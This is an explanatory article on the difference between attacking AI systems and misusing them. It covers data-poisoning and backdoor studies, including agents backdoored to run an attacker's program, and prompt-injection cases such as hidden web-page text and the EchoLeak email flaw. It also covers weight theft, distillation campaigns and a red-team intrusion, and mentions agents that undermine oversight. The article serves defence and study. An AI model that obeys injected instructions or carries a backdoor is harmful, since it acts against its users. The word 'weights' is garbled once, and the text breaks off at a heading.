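# Securing AI systems against attackers and preventing the malicious use of generative AI

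## What is the difference between attacking an AI system and misusing one?

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, code, images, audio or video on request. Attacking an AI system means stealing, corrupting, disabling or hijacking a model, its data or the systems around it, against the interest of the owner or rightful user. Misuse, also called malicious use, means using an AI system to harm other people without tampering with it, for instance by having it write fraudulent emails.

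AI security, in the narrow sense, means protecting AI systems from attack, largely by keeping unauthorized people out and hostile material away from the model. Misuse prevention means stopping, detecting or limiting harmful use, including by authorized users such as paying customers. A company could guard its models well and still sell a service that writes scams for anyone who asks, or it could have a model stolen even though its service refuses every such request.

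### The basic vocabulary

A generative AI system is built around a model. What the model learns is stored in its weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training. The weights can be copied like any other file, and anyone with a copy can run the model and alter it. Some developers therefore keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests. Others publish the weights, and a model whose weights anyone can download is called an open-weight model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time.

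A safeguard is a measure that makes a model or service refuse, block or report harmful requests. Developers train some safeguards into the model and add others as filters, which check the request or inspect the output before the user sees it. Filters are dependable only while the developer controls the machine they run on. Anderljung and Hazell (2023), in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, give the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that people could run themselves. In early versions, users could switch off the safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

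Some misuse is petty. "Serious misuse" means misuse that causes grave harm: help with mass-casualty weapons, damaging cyberattacks, large-scale fraud, and sexual images of children or of people who did not consent.

### What security protects

Computer security has three classic aims. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, integrity means that only people with permission can change it, and availability means that it works when its rightful users need it. A thief who copies a developer's secret weights breaches confidentiality, and so does someone who extracts private training data from a model's answers. Planting doctored material in the training data so that the model later misbehaves (data poisoning) breaches integrity. Flooding a service with traffic until it stops responding attacks availability.

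In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) define a secure AI system as one that meets these three aims despite intentional attacks on its "data, algorithms, or operations". They say a security problem requires a valuable asset, an adversary, and a vulnerability that the adversary can exploit.

A paying customer can misuse a chatbot by asking it for a phishing email that poses as a bank's fraud department and requests a password. The customer is an adversary, but has not exploited a vulnerability, read anything secret, altered the weights, training data or software, or disrupted the service for anyone else. The product worked and the AI company lost no asset, so a security audit of the company could find nothing wrong on the day the emails go out. The losses fall on people who may never have used a chatbot.

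A safeguard might refuse the request, but a good phishing email looks a lot like a real email from a bank, so the request need not look suspicious. The writing also costs very little. Anderljung and Hazell put the price of 750 words at $0.002 in 2023. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), an assessment by the US Government Accountability Office, lists high-quality phishing content among the ways AI has magnified ordinary cyberattacks. Specialists disagree about whether a jailbreak, in which the customer tricks the model out of a refusal, exposes a security flaw, but that question doesn't arise with a plain request.

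### Three questions and four cases

Three questions distinguish attacks from misuse in most incidents: who the adversary is, who suffers the harm, and whether the system is doing what its current user asks. The "current user" is whoever is giving the system instructions at that moment, authorized or not.

In a pure attack, the adversary harms the system's owner or rightful user, and the system is not carrying out a user's request. In pure misuse, the adversary is the user, who gets the system to carry out a request that harms someone else.

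| Case | Adversary | Who suffers | Does the system do what its current user asks? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a developer's secret weights | An outsider or a disloyal employee | The developer | Nobody is asking it for anything | Attack |
| A customer has a chatbot write a scam | The customer | The people who receive it | Yes | Misuse |
| Hidden text on a web page takes over an assistant | Whoever planted the text | The assistant's user, perhaps others | No | Attack, sometimes misuse too |
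| A criminal makes abusive images through a stolen account | The criminal | The people in the images, and the account's owner | Yes, but this user has no right to be there | Both |

Stealing a model's weights is an attack on the AI system, and it is complete once the thief has the file, even if the thief never runs the model. If the thief then strips out the safeguards and has the model write malicious software, that is a separate act of misuse. The same misuse is possible with an open-weight model, which nobody has to steal. Securing weights can therefore prevent misuse only of models whose weights the developer has kept private.

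A hijacked assistant is harder to classify. Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their email to summarise a web page, and the page contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the user's latest messages to a stranger. This is prompt injection, in which instructions in material that a model reads make it act against its user. It is an attack because the user loses private messages and the assistant no longer does what the user asked. If the hidden instruction instead makes the assistant send a fake invoice to everyone in the user's address book, the technique is the same, but the person who planted the text is also misusing an AI system to defraud strangers. They are doing so without an account that the provider could close.

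The case of the abusive images involves both an attack and misuse. A criminal logs in with somebody else's password and has an image generator produce sexual pictures of a real person who never agreed to them. The break-in is an ordinary security failure, while the pictures would be misuse even if the criminal had made them from their own account. A second login check keeps the criminal out of this account but doesn't stop them from opening another, and a filter on the images doesn't help the person who has lost control of their account. Because the provider's records name the account holder rather than the criminal, banning the account may punish one of the victims. It is better to record both an attack and a misuse than to argue over which it was, since logging only a compromised account would leave out the pictures, which are the worst part.

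Cyberattacks that criminals carry out with AI can also be mistaken for attacks on AI systems because of their name. GAO describes a low-skilled intruder who, in February 2026, used several commercial generative AI services in a widespread attack on devices with weak passwords. The intruder misused the AI services as tools to attack the devices.

Events with no adversary belong to a third category, which covers accidents and harmful model behaviour that nobody prompted. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), guidance from the US government bodies NIST, NSA and CISA, uses the term "control incident" for cases in which an AI agent, undirected by its operator or any adversary, takes significant actions that compromise the operator's limits or oversight.

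### Why "safety" and "security" cause so much confusion

The confusion arises partly because people don't say what they want to keep secure. Lin and colleagues mean the AI system. "National security" and "public security" refer to the security of a population, which an AI system can threaten even when it is working properly.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), which grew out of a workshop at Oxford in February 2017, treated malicious use as a subject of its own. Brundage, Avin and colleagues observed that earlier work had paid more attention to unintentional harms, such as algorithmic bias, than to people who set out to do damage. They defined malicious use "loosely" as all practices meant to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society, and sorted the threats into digital, physical and political ones. Their scope included both misusing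 AI systems and compromising them in order to undermine somebody else's security. The digital threats, for example, include both AI-assisted phishing and data poisoning.

Anderljung and Hazell took a narrower definition from that report, describing misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes". This excludes accidents and incompetent use. They admit that "harmful" depends on one's values, which makes misuse a contentious and political concept, and they try to stick to cases that large parts of society would recognise. Their survey includes the Chinese government's use of AI in persecuting the Uyghurs. In that case the adversary controls the system, so better security would not help the victims and might even help the government by protecting its control.

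Safety engineers use "misuse" for something milder. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026), a critique of how AI developers manage risk, cites the engineering principle that designers should anticipate "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which follows from predictable human behaviour. A driver who trusts a driver-assistance system too much and looks at a phone is misusing the system in the engineers' sense, but not in Anderljung and Hazell's, because the driver intends no harm.

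Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed a middle ground in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, and their framework probably explains the disagreement best. They use two tests to separate safety from security. The first is whether there is an adversary, since security work assumes somebody is trying to cause harm, while safety work has mostly dealt with accidents. The second is whether the work protects the world from the system (safety) or the system from attackers (security). The tests agree on textbook cases. A self-driving car that accidentally hits a pedestrian is a safety problem by both tests, and poisoned training data is a security problem by both. The tests conflict on misuse, because a scammer is an adversary, which points to security, but the victims are people outside the system, which points to safety. Each test gives a clear answer on its own,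 so people who rely on different tests will classify misuse differently.

An adversary also changes what the developer has to optimise. Against accidents, the developer picks defences that minimise the average harm over the requests ordinary people send, which follow a fairly stable pattern. Against an adversary, the developer has to minimise the maximum harm over every request the adversary might devise, while the adversary watches the defences and adapts. Qi and colleagues call this a min-max game. A filter that misses one harmful request in ten thousand works well if harmful requests arrive by chance, but poorly if somebody can find the request that slips through and send it repeatedly. Misuse prevention resembles security in this respect, even though it protects the same people that safety work aims to protect.

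Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. They illustrate this with a message that Alice sends to Bob. Noise on the line may garble the message, so Alice attaches a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob checks that it still matches. A checksum doesn't protect against Eve, who wants to alter the message on purpose, because she can compute a new one for the altered text. To stop Eve, Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key she shares with Bob. By the same reasoning, false medical advice from a flawed model is a safety failure, and deliberate misuse is a security problem.

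Ordinary scams fit this scheme badly, though. Lin and colleagues' main example of deliberate misuse is an attacker who forces a model past its safety filters, which is at least an attack on the system. A scammer who asks a model for help and gets it acts intentionally, so the case is not an accident, but the scammer does not compromise the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Later writers have borrowed the definitions without resolving this problem. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents, adopts them and then groups safety with robustness and security with privacy, for the practical reason that each pair shares defences.

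The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, classes misuse under safety rather than security. In the passages that Lin and colleagues quote, safety includes keeping AI from "being used for nefarious purposes", while security covers only resilience against "technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks" of a model's source code. This arrangement is workable, and it puts the boundary between safety and security about where the boundary between misuse and attack falls. Zhao (2026), in *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, passes on a rule of thumb that draws a similar line: safety concerns harm that the system does to its environment, and security concerns harm that the environment does to the system. Zhao objects that Chinese engineers write *anquan* for both, and he proposes a separate word, *anbao*, for security.

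Industry has not agreed on how to distinguish attacks from misuse. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025), from the chip maker NVIDIA, puts "adversarial threats and misuse" under security. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) defines AI security partly as protection from "unauthorized use", which may or may not cover a paying customer who breaks the terms of service. Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) combine the two in one category, "Security and Misuse", in *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, a scheme for auditors. They also report that at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk now exist.

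Blurring the distinction could cause misunderstandings about what a policy covers. Qi and colleagues imagine academics who campaign for "AI safety" rules and mean the term to include security, while policymakers read it more narrowly and leave security out. The word "security" could cause the same confusion over whether misuse is included. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) raises a related worry, that developers who borrow established safety and security terms without the rigour behind them can give people a false sense of assurance.

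### The renaming of the British institute

The most public example came from Britain, where the government announced its AI Safety Institute, a body for testing advanced models, in November 2023. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology minister, said at the Munich Security Conference that it would become the AI Security Institute. People could easily take the new name to mean the protection of computers, as TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* shows.

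In the official documents, however, "security" means the security of the public, as it did for Brundage and colleagues. The UK government's press release on the change, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, introduced a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) justified the name by citing the dangers of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, which are all things people might do with AI rather than attacks on AI systems.

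It is less clear how much the institute's work changed. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said in remarks carried by ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established* that the focus had been on security from the start. The government did rule out some subjects, stating that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (quoted in GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*). At least officially, accidents and unprompted behaviour stayed on the agenda, since a ministerial statement of 24 February, available through Parallel Parliament (2025), mentions risks from "the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors. *The Conscience Fallacy* nevertheless treats the renaming as an open move from safety to security, and finds the same tendency in the frameworks that frontier developers publish for managing severe risks.

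### NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) instead divides the subject by what an organisation has to do. In *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft from December 2025, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues apply NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft has three focus areas. "Secure" covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, including their data and supply chains. "Defend" covers using AI for cyber defence, for example to pick out the real threats among many alerts. "Thwart" covers withstanding attacks in which the adversary uses AI.

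NIST draws the three areas as overlapping circles because each supports the others. An AI tool that detects intruders is more useful when they cannot tamper with it, and knowing how criminals use AI helps an organisation decide what to secure.

Stolen weights and hijacked assistants fall under Secure. The phishing email falls under Thwart, the part of the draft profile that covers how organisations whose staff receive such emails can strengthen their own systems. Thwart does not address whether the AI provider should have written the email. Megas and colleagues also limit the profile to cybersecurity, so in the case of the abusive images, it could help with the stolen account but not with the images. An organisation could follow the whole profile and still have no policy on most kinds of serious misuse.

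The profile is unfinished. Public comment closed on 30 January 2026, and NIST lists the need for a consistent AI taxonomy among the main themes of a workshop held that month. ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and Its Just the Beginning* (2025) reported that a fuller draft, the initial public draft, would come out early in 2026. In mid-November, after more working sessions in April and May, the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, still offered only the preliminary draft and gave the status as "Reviewing Comments". ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term NIST now uses for AI.) According to NIST's *Cyber AI Profile Roadmap* (2025), a third workshop and the final version will follow the public draft.

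NIST's work on incidents comes closer to distinguishing attacks from misuse. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin of 2 November, announces a report that covers cyberattacks on AI systems separately from harms from "misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions".

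## How are AI systems attacked, and what protects them?

Attackers can target an AI system at any stage of its development or use. They can plant material in the training data while the developer is gathering it, or steal the model's weights after training. When the model is offered as a service, a rival can copy its abilities by collecting its answers. When it acts as an agent for users, outsiders can covertly give it their own instructions. Some defences come from decades of ordinary computer security. Others, which depend on telling hostile text from harmless text, are much weaker.

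### Poisoned training data

Large language models, the models behind chatbots, learn in two main phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. In post-training, the developer uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples to teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Anyone can try to get text into the pretraining data by publishing a web page.

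The best-studied kind of data poisoning installs a backdoor. The attacker writes documents that pair a particular phrase, the trigger, with some unwanted behaviour, and leaves them where the developer's web crawler will pick them up. A model trained on these documents learns the pairing, but behaves normally unless the trigger appears in its input. Ordinary tests don't contain the trigger, so the developer has no particular reason to suspect anything.

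Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. If so, large models are fairly safe, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to write more of it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models) and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase.

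The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. Souly and colleagues measured success by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, a score for how improbable the text is. An increase of 50 already means noticeably garbled output, and by the end of training the increase exceeded 200.

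The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which means further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. The attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on the amount of clean data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

These results are good evidence against the percentage assumption, but they don't show that 250 web pages can hijack a commercial chatbot. The models were small by the standards of frontier developers, and producing gibberish is about the simplest behaviour to plant, one Anthropic itself described as low-stakes. Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining would survive realistic post-training. In one of their side experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

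In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) included that missing step and tested a far more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of a pretraining set of 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server. They gave the agent 32 tries at each task and counted the attack as successful if any try produced the malicious command.

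For the largest model tested, with 4 billion parameters, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of tasks when the trigger was ordinary text that could turn up naturally on the victim's machine. It succeeded on 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to place where the agent would read it. With the ordinary trigger, the attack succeeded less often on smaller models, at 51.9% for 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% for 0.6 billion. It is unknown whether this trend continues up to frontier models, because only a large developer could afford the test. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on tests of ability, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the poisoning.

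However, Hu and colleagues used far more poisoned documents, roughly 500,000 or 0.1% of the corpus. When they cut the number to 2,500, using the rare string, the attack succeeded on 1.4% of tasks, a figure from a single training run. So a harmful action that has to survive post-training seems to take many more poisoned documents than gibberish does. Neither experiment shows that 250 documents can turn an agent against its user.

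*Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of threats and safeguards, groups defenses by whether they act before, during or after training. Before training, developers can keep provenance records, which list where each file came from and who has handled it. A record usually includes a fingerprint, a short code computed from the file's contents that stops matching if anyone changes the file. Supply-chain checks do the same for datasets, models and software that come from outside developers. These well-understood methods catch tampering that happens after the fingerprint is taken, but they can't detect that a web page was already poisoned when the crawler collected it.

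To remove poisoned documents, the developer needs a filter that can recognise them from their text. Hu and colleagues made their most effective poisoned documents look like routine technical writing, which leaves few signs for a filter to detect. The filter would also have to catch almost all of them, since a small number left in the data may be enough for the attack to work.

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report even worse results for filters in *Phantom Transfer*. They told one model to admire a target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom, and had it write very short answers to everyday requests. They then removed every answer that seemed to hint at the target. The remaining answers looked harmless. For example, the answer to a request asking what an API is was "A software intermediary." Other models trained on these answers still came to favour the target. In one comparison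 using three models and a pro-Reagan dataset, the attack's success rate ranged from 6% to 96%, against zero for models trained on clean answers.

None of the 11 defences tried on the data reliably stopped the attack. One was a filter model given an exact description of how the attack worked and which target it promoted. Another used a separate model to rewrite every answer.

In almost all of these datasets, every example was poisoned. The effect depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number, the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found for backdoors. An attacker would therefore probably have to supply a large part of a fine-tuning set, for instance by working for a data contractor or publishing a popular dataset. So it is worth checking who supplied the data, even when nobody can find anything wrong with the text.

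After training, the developer can audit the model by questioning it at length or examining its internal workings. Audits sometimes caught the models that Draganov and colleagues had poisoned, but they did worse when the behaviour appeared only in response to a trigger the auditor didn't know. Record-keeping to defend against poisoning is mature, but detecting poisoning is still a research problem.

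### Stealing the weights

A thief who wants a model's weights first needs a way into the developer's network. They might steal an employee's password, pay an insider or exploit a software flaw. They then work their way to a machine that stores or runs the model and copy out the weights, which the developer can't disable once they're stolen.

Protection against the theft of model weights is usually measured with the five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined each level by the kind of attacker that a system could probably keep out.

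| Level | Attackers that the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, describes a report co-written by the firm's chief executive. The report lists 38 distinct ways to reach a model's weights and estimates which kinds of attacker could manage each one. This is more useful than asking whether a developer is secure, since the same data centre may be safe from a criminal gang but not from a foreign intelligence service.

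Developers protect model weights in large part by limiting how many places hold them and how many people can reach them. *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although the speaker expects developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. Developers can also encrypt the files and require a second person to approve any access.

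Because the weразights are large files, developers can also slow a theft by limiting outgoing traffic from the machines that hold them. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them out in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. With a limit of 10 megabits per second, the same theft takes more than nine days, which gives the security team a decent chance of noticing. Anthropic described a limit of this kind in May 2025, when it adopted a stricter security standard called ASL-3.

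Developers say little publicly about which RAND level they reach. The speaker in *Security* says the levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and offers only a personal estimate. Anthropic did say which attackers its 2025 standard was meant to protect against, but it excluded state programmes that specifically target the company. Those attackers matter most at the top of RAND's scale. A company's description of the attackers it plans for is also weaker evidence of its security than the result of an outside test.

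Level 5 still appears to be some way off. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, whose first revision appeared in 2026, sets out requirements for systems that could plausibly withstand institutions with "expertise years ahead of the public state of the art". In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a national effort to reach that level, which suggests that the leading developers have not yet done so. Nevo also warns that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. If so, a developer that doesn't improve its security could become more vulnerable as the attackers it planned for become more skilled.

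Besides model weights, attackers may want to steal the techniques and design knowledge that make models better, which are the subject of RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026). This knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's heads, so a developer can't secure it in one place as it can with weights. Some of it could leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The report identifies 44 ways to obtain it and proposes another five-level scale.

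### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without access to its weights, using a method called distillation. The rival sends the stronger model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The copy is incomplete because it picks up only what the questions brought out, but copying saves the rival a lot of expensive trial and error.

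Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but distillation counts as an attack on the AI system when an outsider does it against the owner's interest, typically in breach of the terms of service. That outsider may well be a paying customer, so the distinction between attackers and authorised users, which works well enough for stolen weights, is not much help here.

On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling AI models on an industrial scale. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens, over millions of requests, from models including Claude, GPT, Gemini and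 Grok. They add that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

According to the advisory, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They got around geographic restrictions through a grey market of resellers known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocked one route, automated systems switched to another. The companies also sought the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is more useful for training a student model than a bare answer.

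The agencies also call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". That is harder to establish than the collection of answers, because measuring how much of a model's ability came from another model's answers would ideally mean comparing it with the same model trained without them. Anthropic has separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven China-based labs, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) points out that neither disclosure measures how large a part distillation plays in China's AI sector as a whole.

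An AI company cannot protect its model by withholding answers from customers, because those answers are what it sells. The advisory therefore recommends looking for suspicious patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately uses its maximum allowance, or a personal subscription with as much traffic as a large company. It also recommends that model providers, cloud platforms and resellers share information, since a campaign that is enormous in total may look unremarkable to each of them.

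The agencies' remaining suggestion is that providers subtly alter their answers when they suspect distillation, so that the resulting model learns less. This could work, but customers who are wrongly suspected would get worse answers and might never find out. The advisory also says that the accused companies already run quality checks to spot such countermeasures.

These measures resemble fraud detection in banking, a fairly mature field, and can make distillation slower and more expensive. There is less reason to think they can stop a determined company. The automatic switching between routes suggests that the people running these campaigns treat being blocked as a routine nuisance.

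### Agents and prompt injection

An agent is a model connected to tools so that it can read email, browse the web, edit files or run commands for a user. It has to read whatever a task involves, including material written by strangers. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides an instruction in that material, and if the model follows it, the agent carries it out with the user's permissions. The user is usually a victim of this attack, unlike in a jailbreak, where the user is trying to trick the model.

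Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. When a website looks up a customer in a database, it can send the command and the customer's name separately, so the database won't run the name as a command even if someone has registered under a name that looks like one. A language model has no such separation. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of any web page it reads as one sequence of tokens, and generates its output from the whole sequence.

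Developers label the different parts of a model's input and train the model to give the user's words priority over a web page's. But the model learns this priority as a tendency from examples, and nothing in its design enforces it. An attacker can keep looking for wording that the examples didn't cover.

Perfect labels would not fully solve the problem either. People often want an agent to follow instructions in a document, such as when they ask it to fill in a form according to the notes at the top. A rule against obeying documents would prevent a lot of ordinary work. The agent has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's purpose, and attackers can write instructions that appear to serve it.

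In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that large companies were using to search their email and files. The firm named the flaw EchoLeak and demonstrated that it could be exploited. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot, and the employee did not have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot a related question, it could retrieve the email as background material, follow the instructions and leak internal information to the attacker. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said that no customers had been harmed.

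Measured success rates for attacks have fallen. In August 2025, Anthropic began testing a version of Claude that operates the Chrome browser. It reported that across 123 test cases, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without special protections and 11.2% of the time with them. By November, it reported a rate of about 1% for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, with newer protections. Anthropic was testing its own product, and both models and attacks have changed since.

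Even if each malicious email has only a 1% chance of success, an attacker can plant a hundred of them for almost nothing. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, so the actual chance may be lower if the emails are near-copies of a trick the model resists, or higher if the attacker learns from each failure.

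It is safer to assume that some prompt injections will get through and to limit the damage they can do. An agent that only summarises web pages doesn't need to send email, so its developer can withhold that ability. The developer can also run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment where it can't reach the user's other files and accounts. Before the riskiest actions, such as paying money or deleting data, the agent can ask a person to confirm.

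Hu and colleagues recommend much the same defences against backdoors. Whatever the trigger was, the agent must eventually try to run a harmful command, and the developer can check the command then. Controlling actions is attractive mainly because it can stop an attack that nobody recognised in the text. It also covers both poisoned training data and hidden instructions, so a developer doesn't have to know which one caused the command.

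These controls can make AI systems less useful, and they leave gaps. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers, look through private correspondence and send replies, and together these abilities are all an attacker needs to leak private data. Removing any one of them makes it a poor email assistant. A sandbox with web access can still let data out. People asked to confirm actions every few minutes tend to start approving them without reading, and many users couldn't tell a harmful command from a harmless one anyway. Limited permissions and sandboxes are mature techniques, but nobody has found a way to make a general-purpose agent safe when it has wide permissions and can read anything.

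The controls on what an agent may do also depend on the software that connects it to its tools, which has to enforce them. Much of this software uses the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Matthews (2026), in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'*, reported in late November that researchers at the firm Alt Security had found dozens of flaws in products built around the protocol. In controlled experiments, the researchers got past security checks in software by Amazon Web Services. Developers had released fixes for the five flaws that the researchers had made public, but many of those reported privately had not yet been fixed.

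### The break-in at Anthropic

In October 2026, a startup called Cathedral showed that an intruder can get deep into an AI company without attacking a model. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents got into some of Anthropic's internal systems through third-party software of the kind businesses use for administration, sales, human resources and IT. Cathedral ran the test under a programme that lets outside researchers look for flaws in Anthropic's systems and report them. It says its agents reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

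Anthropic confirmed the intrusion but described it as limited. It said that the agents had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights, that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the implications for national security and of not disclosing all its testing. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum. Neither side has named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders can't resolve much of the dispute.

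The intruders' route deserves more attention than the argument over severity. Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, gave up, and attacked a supplier's product instead (Tangermann, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, 2026). The twelve-hour figure presumably excludes those days. If Anthropic is right, its own defences held and the intruders went around them. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding company Cognition, called connections between outside apps and corporate systems a huge problem for everyone (Crónica Viva, *EEUU*, 2026).

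The weights stayed out of reach, which is encouraging and fits the advice to keep them well away from office systems. But this is weak evidence about what would happen in a real theft, because Cathedral says it deliberately held back, and a spy would not. The messages and transcripts also matter more than they might seem to, since they are among the places where RAND expects to find a developer's technical know-how. Even without touching the weights, an intruder could learn something that took the company years to work out.

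Businesses already know a good deal about preventing this sort of intrusion. They can keep a list of their suppliers, give each product only the access it needs, install fixes promptly and watch for unusual activity. These measures are mature, in that engineers broadly agree on them and an auditor can check whether a company has taken them. Filters for poisoned text and training that teaches a model to ignore hidden instructions are not yet mature in this way. The mature measures fail mostly because a company has to apply them to every product, including routine software it didn't write, and an intruder needs only one that was overlooked.

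AI is also shortening the time that defenders have. By custom, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to fix the flaw before publishing. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, cuts the wait for flaws that Anthropic finds from 90 days to 30 for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 for the rest, in response to the use of AI to find vulnerabilities. If one company's AI can find a flaw, an attacker's AI may find it too, and a long wait then mostly helps the attacker. But a short wait puts pressure on small suppliers, and if they miss the deadline, their customers will be running software with a published flaw and no fix.

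## What malicious uses of generative AI have been documented?

Most people who have misused generative AI opened an account, or bought access from a reseller, and asked the model for what they wanted, without having to break into anything. Investigators have documented serious misuse of this kind in cybercrime, fraud and the creation of sexual images. For biological and chemical weapons, the evidence consists of experiments and some worrying research projects, with no comparable record of victims.

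The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., February 2026) concluded that AI-assisted scams, blackmail and non-consensual sexual images are well documented, but that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are. That still seems right. Most of the totals are rough, although some individual cases are known in great detail.

### What company threat reports can show

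Much of the evidence comes from the companies whose models people misused. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that investigates misuse of Claude, drawing on detection tools, enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public information. The team works out what the user was doing, bans the accounts involved and publishes some of the cases.

These investigators see the offender's instructions to the model, which police and victims rarely see, and they sometimes see them while the offender is still preparing the operation. But they see only what their tools or informants flag, and they usually lose track of an operation once its output leaves the platform. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no record with a provider.

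The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), released in September, describes its cases as the most notable and novel the company had found, and says they aren't typical. These cases are therefore better evidence of what offenders can do than of what they usually do.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that 67.3% of these accounts used AI for offensive tooling such as malware. This figure covers only the accounts Anthropic caught, so the share among all misusers is lower if its filters recognise malware more easily than other kinds of misuse. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether a rise in bans came from more misuse or better detection.

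The May edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini, Google's own model, and on the work of Mandiant, a Google-owned firm that investigates break-ins for the victims. Google can therefore also learn of attacks in which the attacker used another company's AI.

### Cyberattacks

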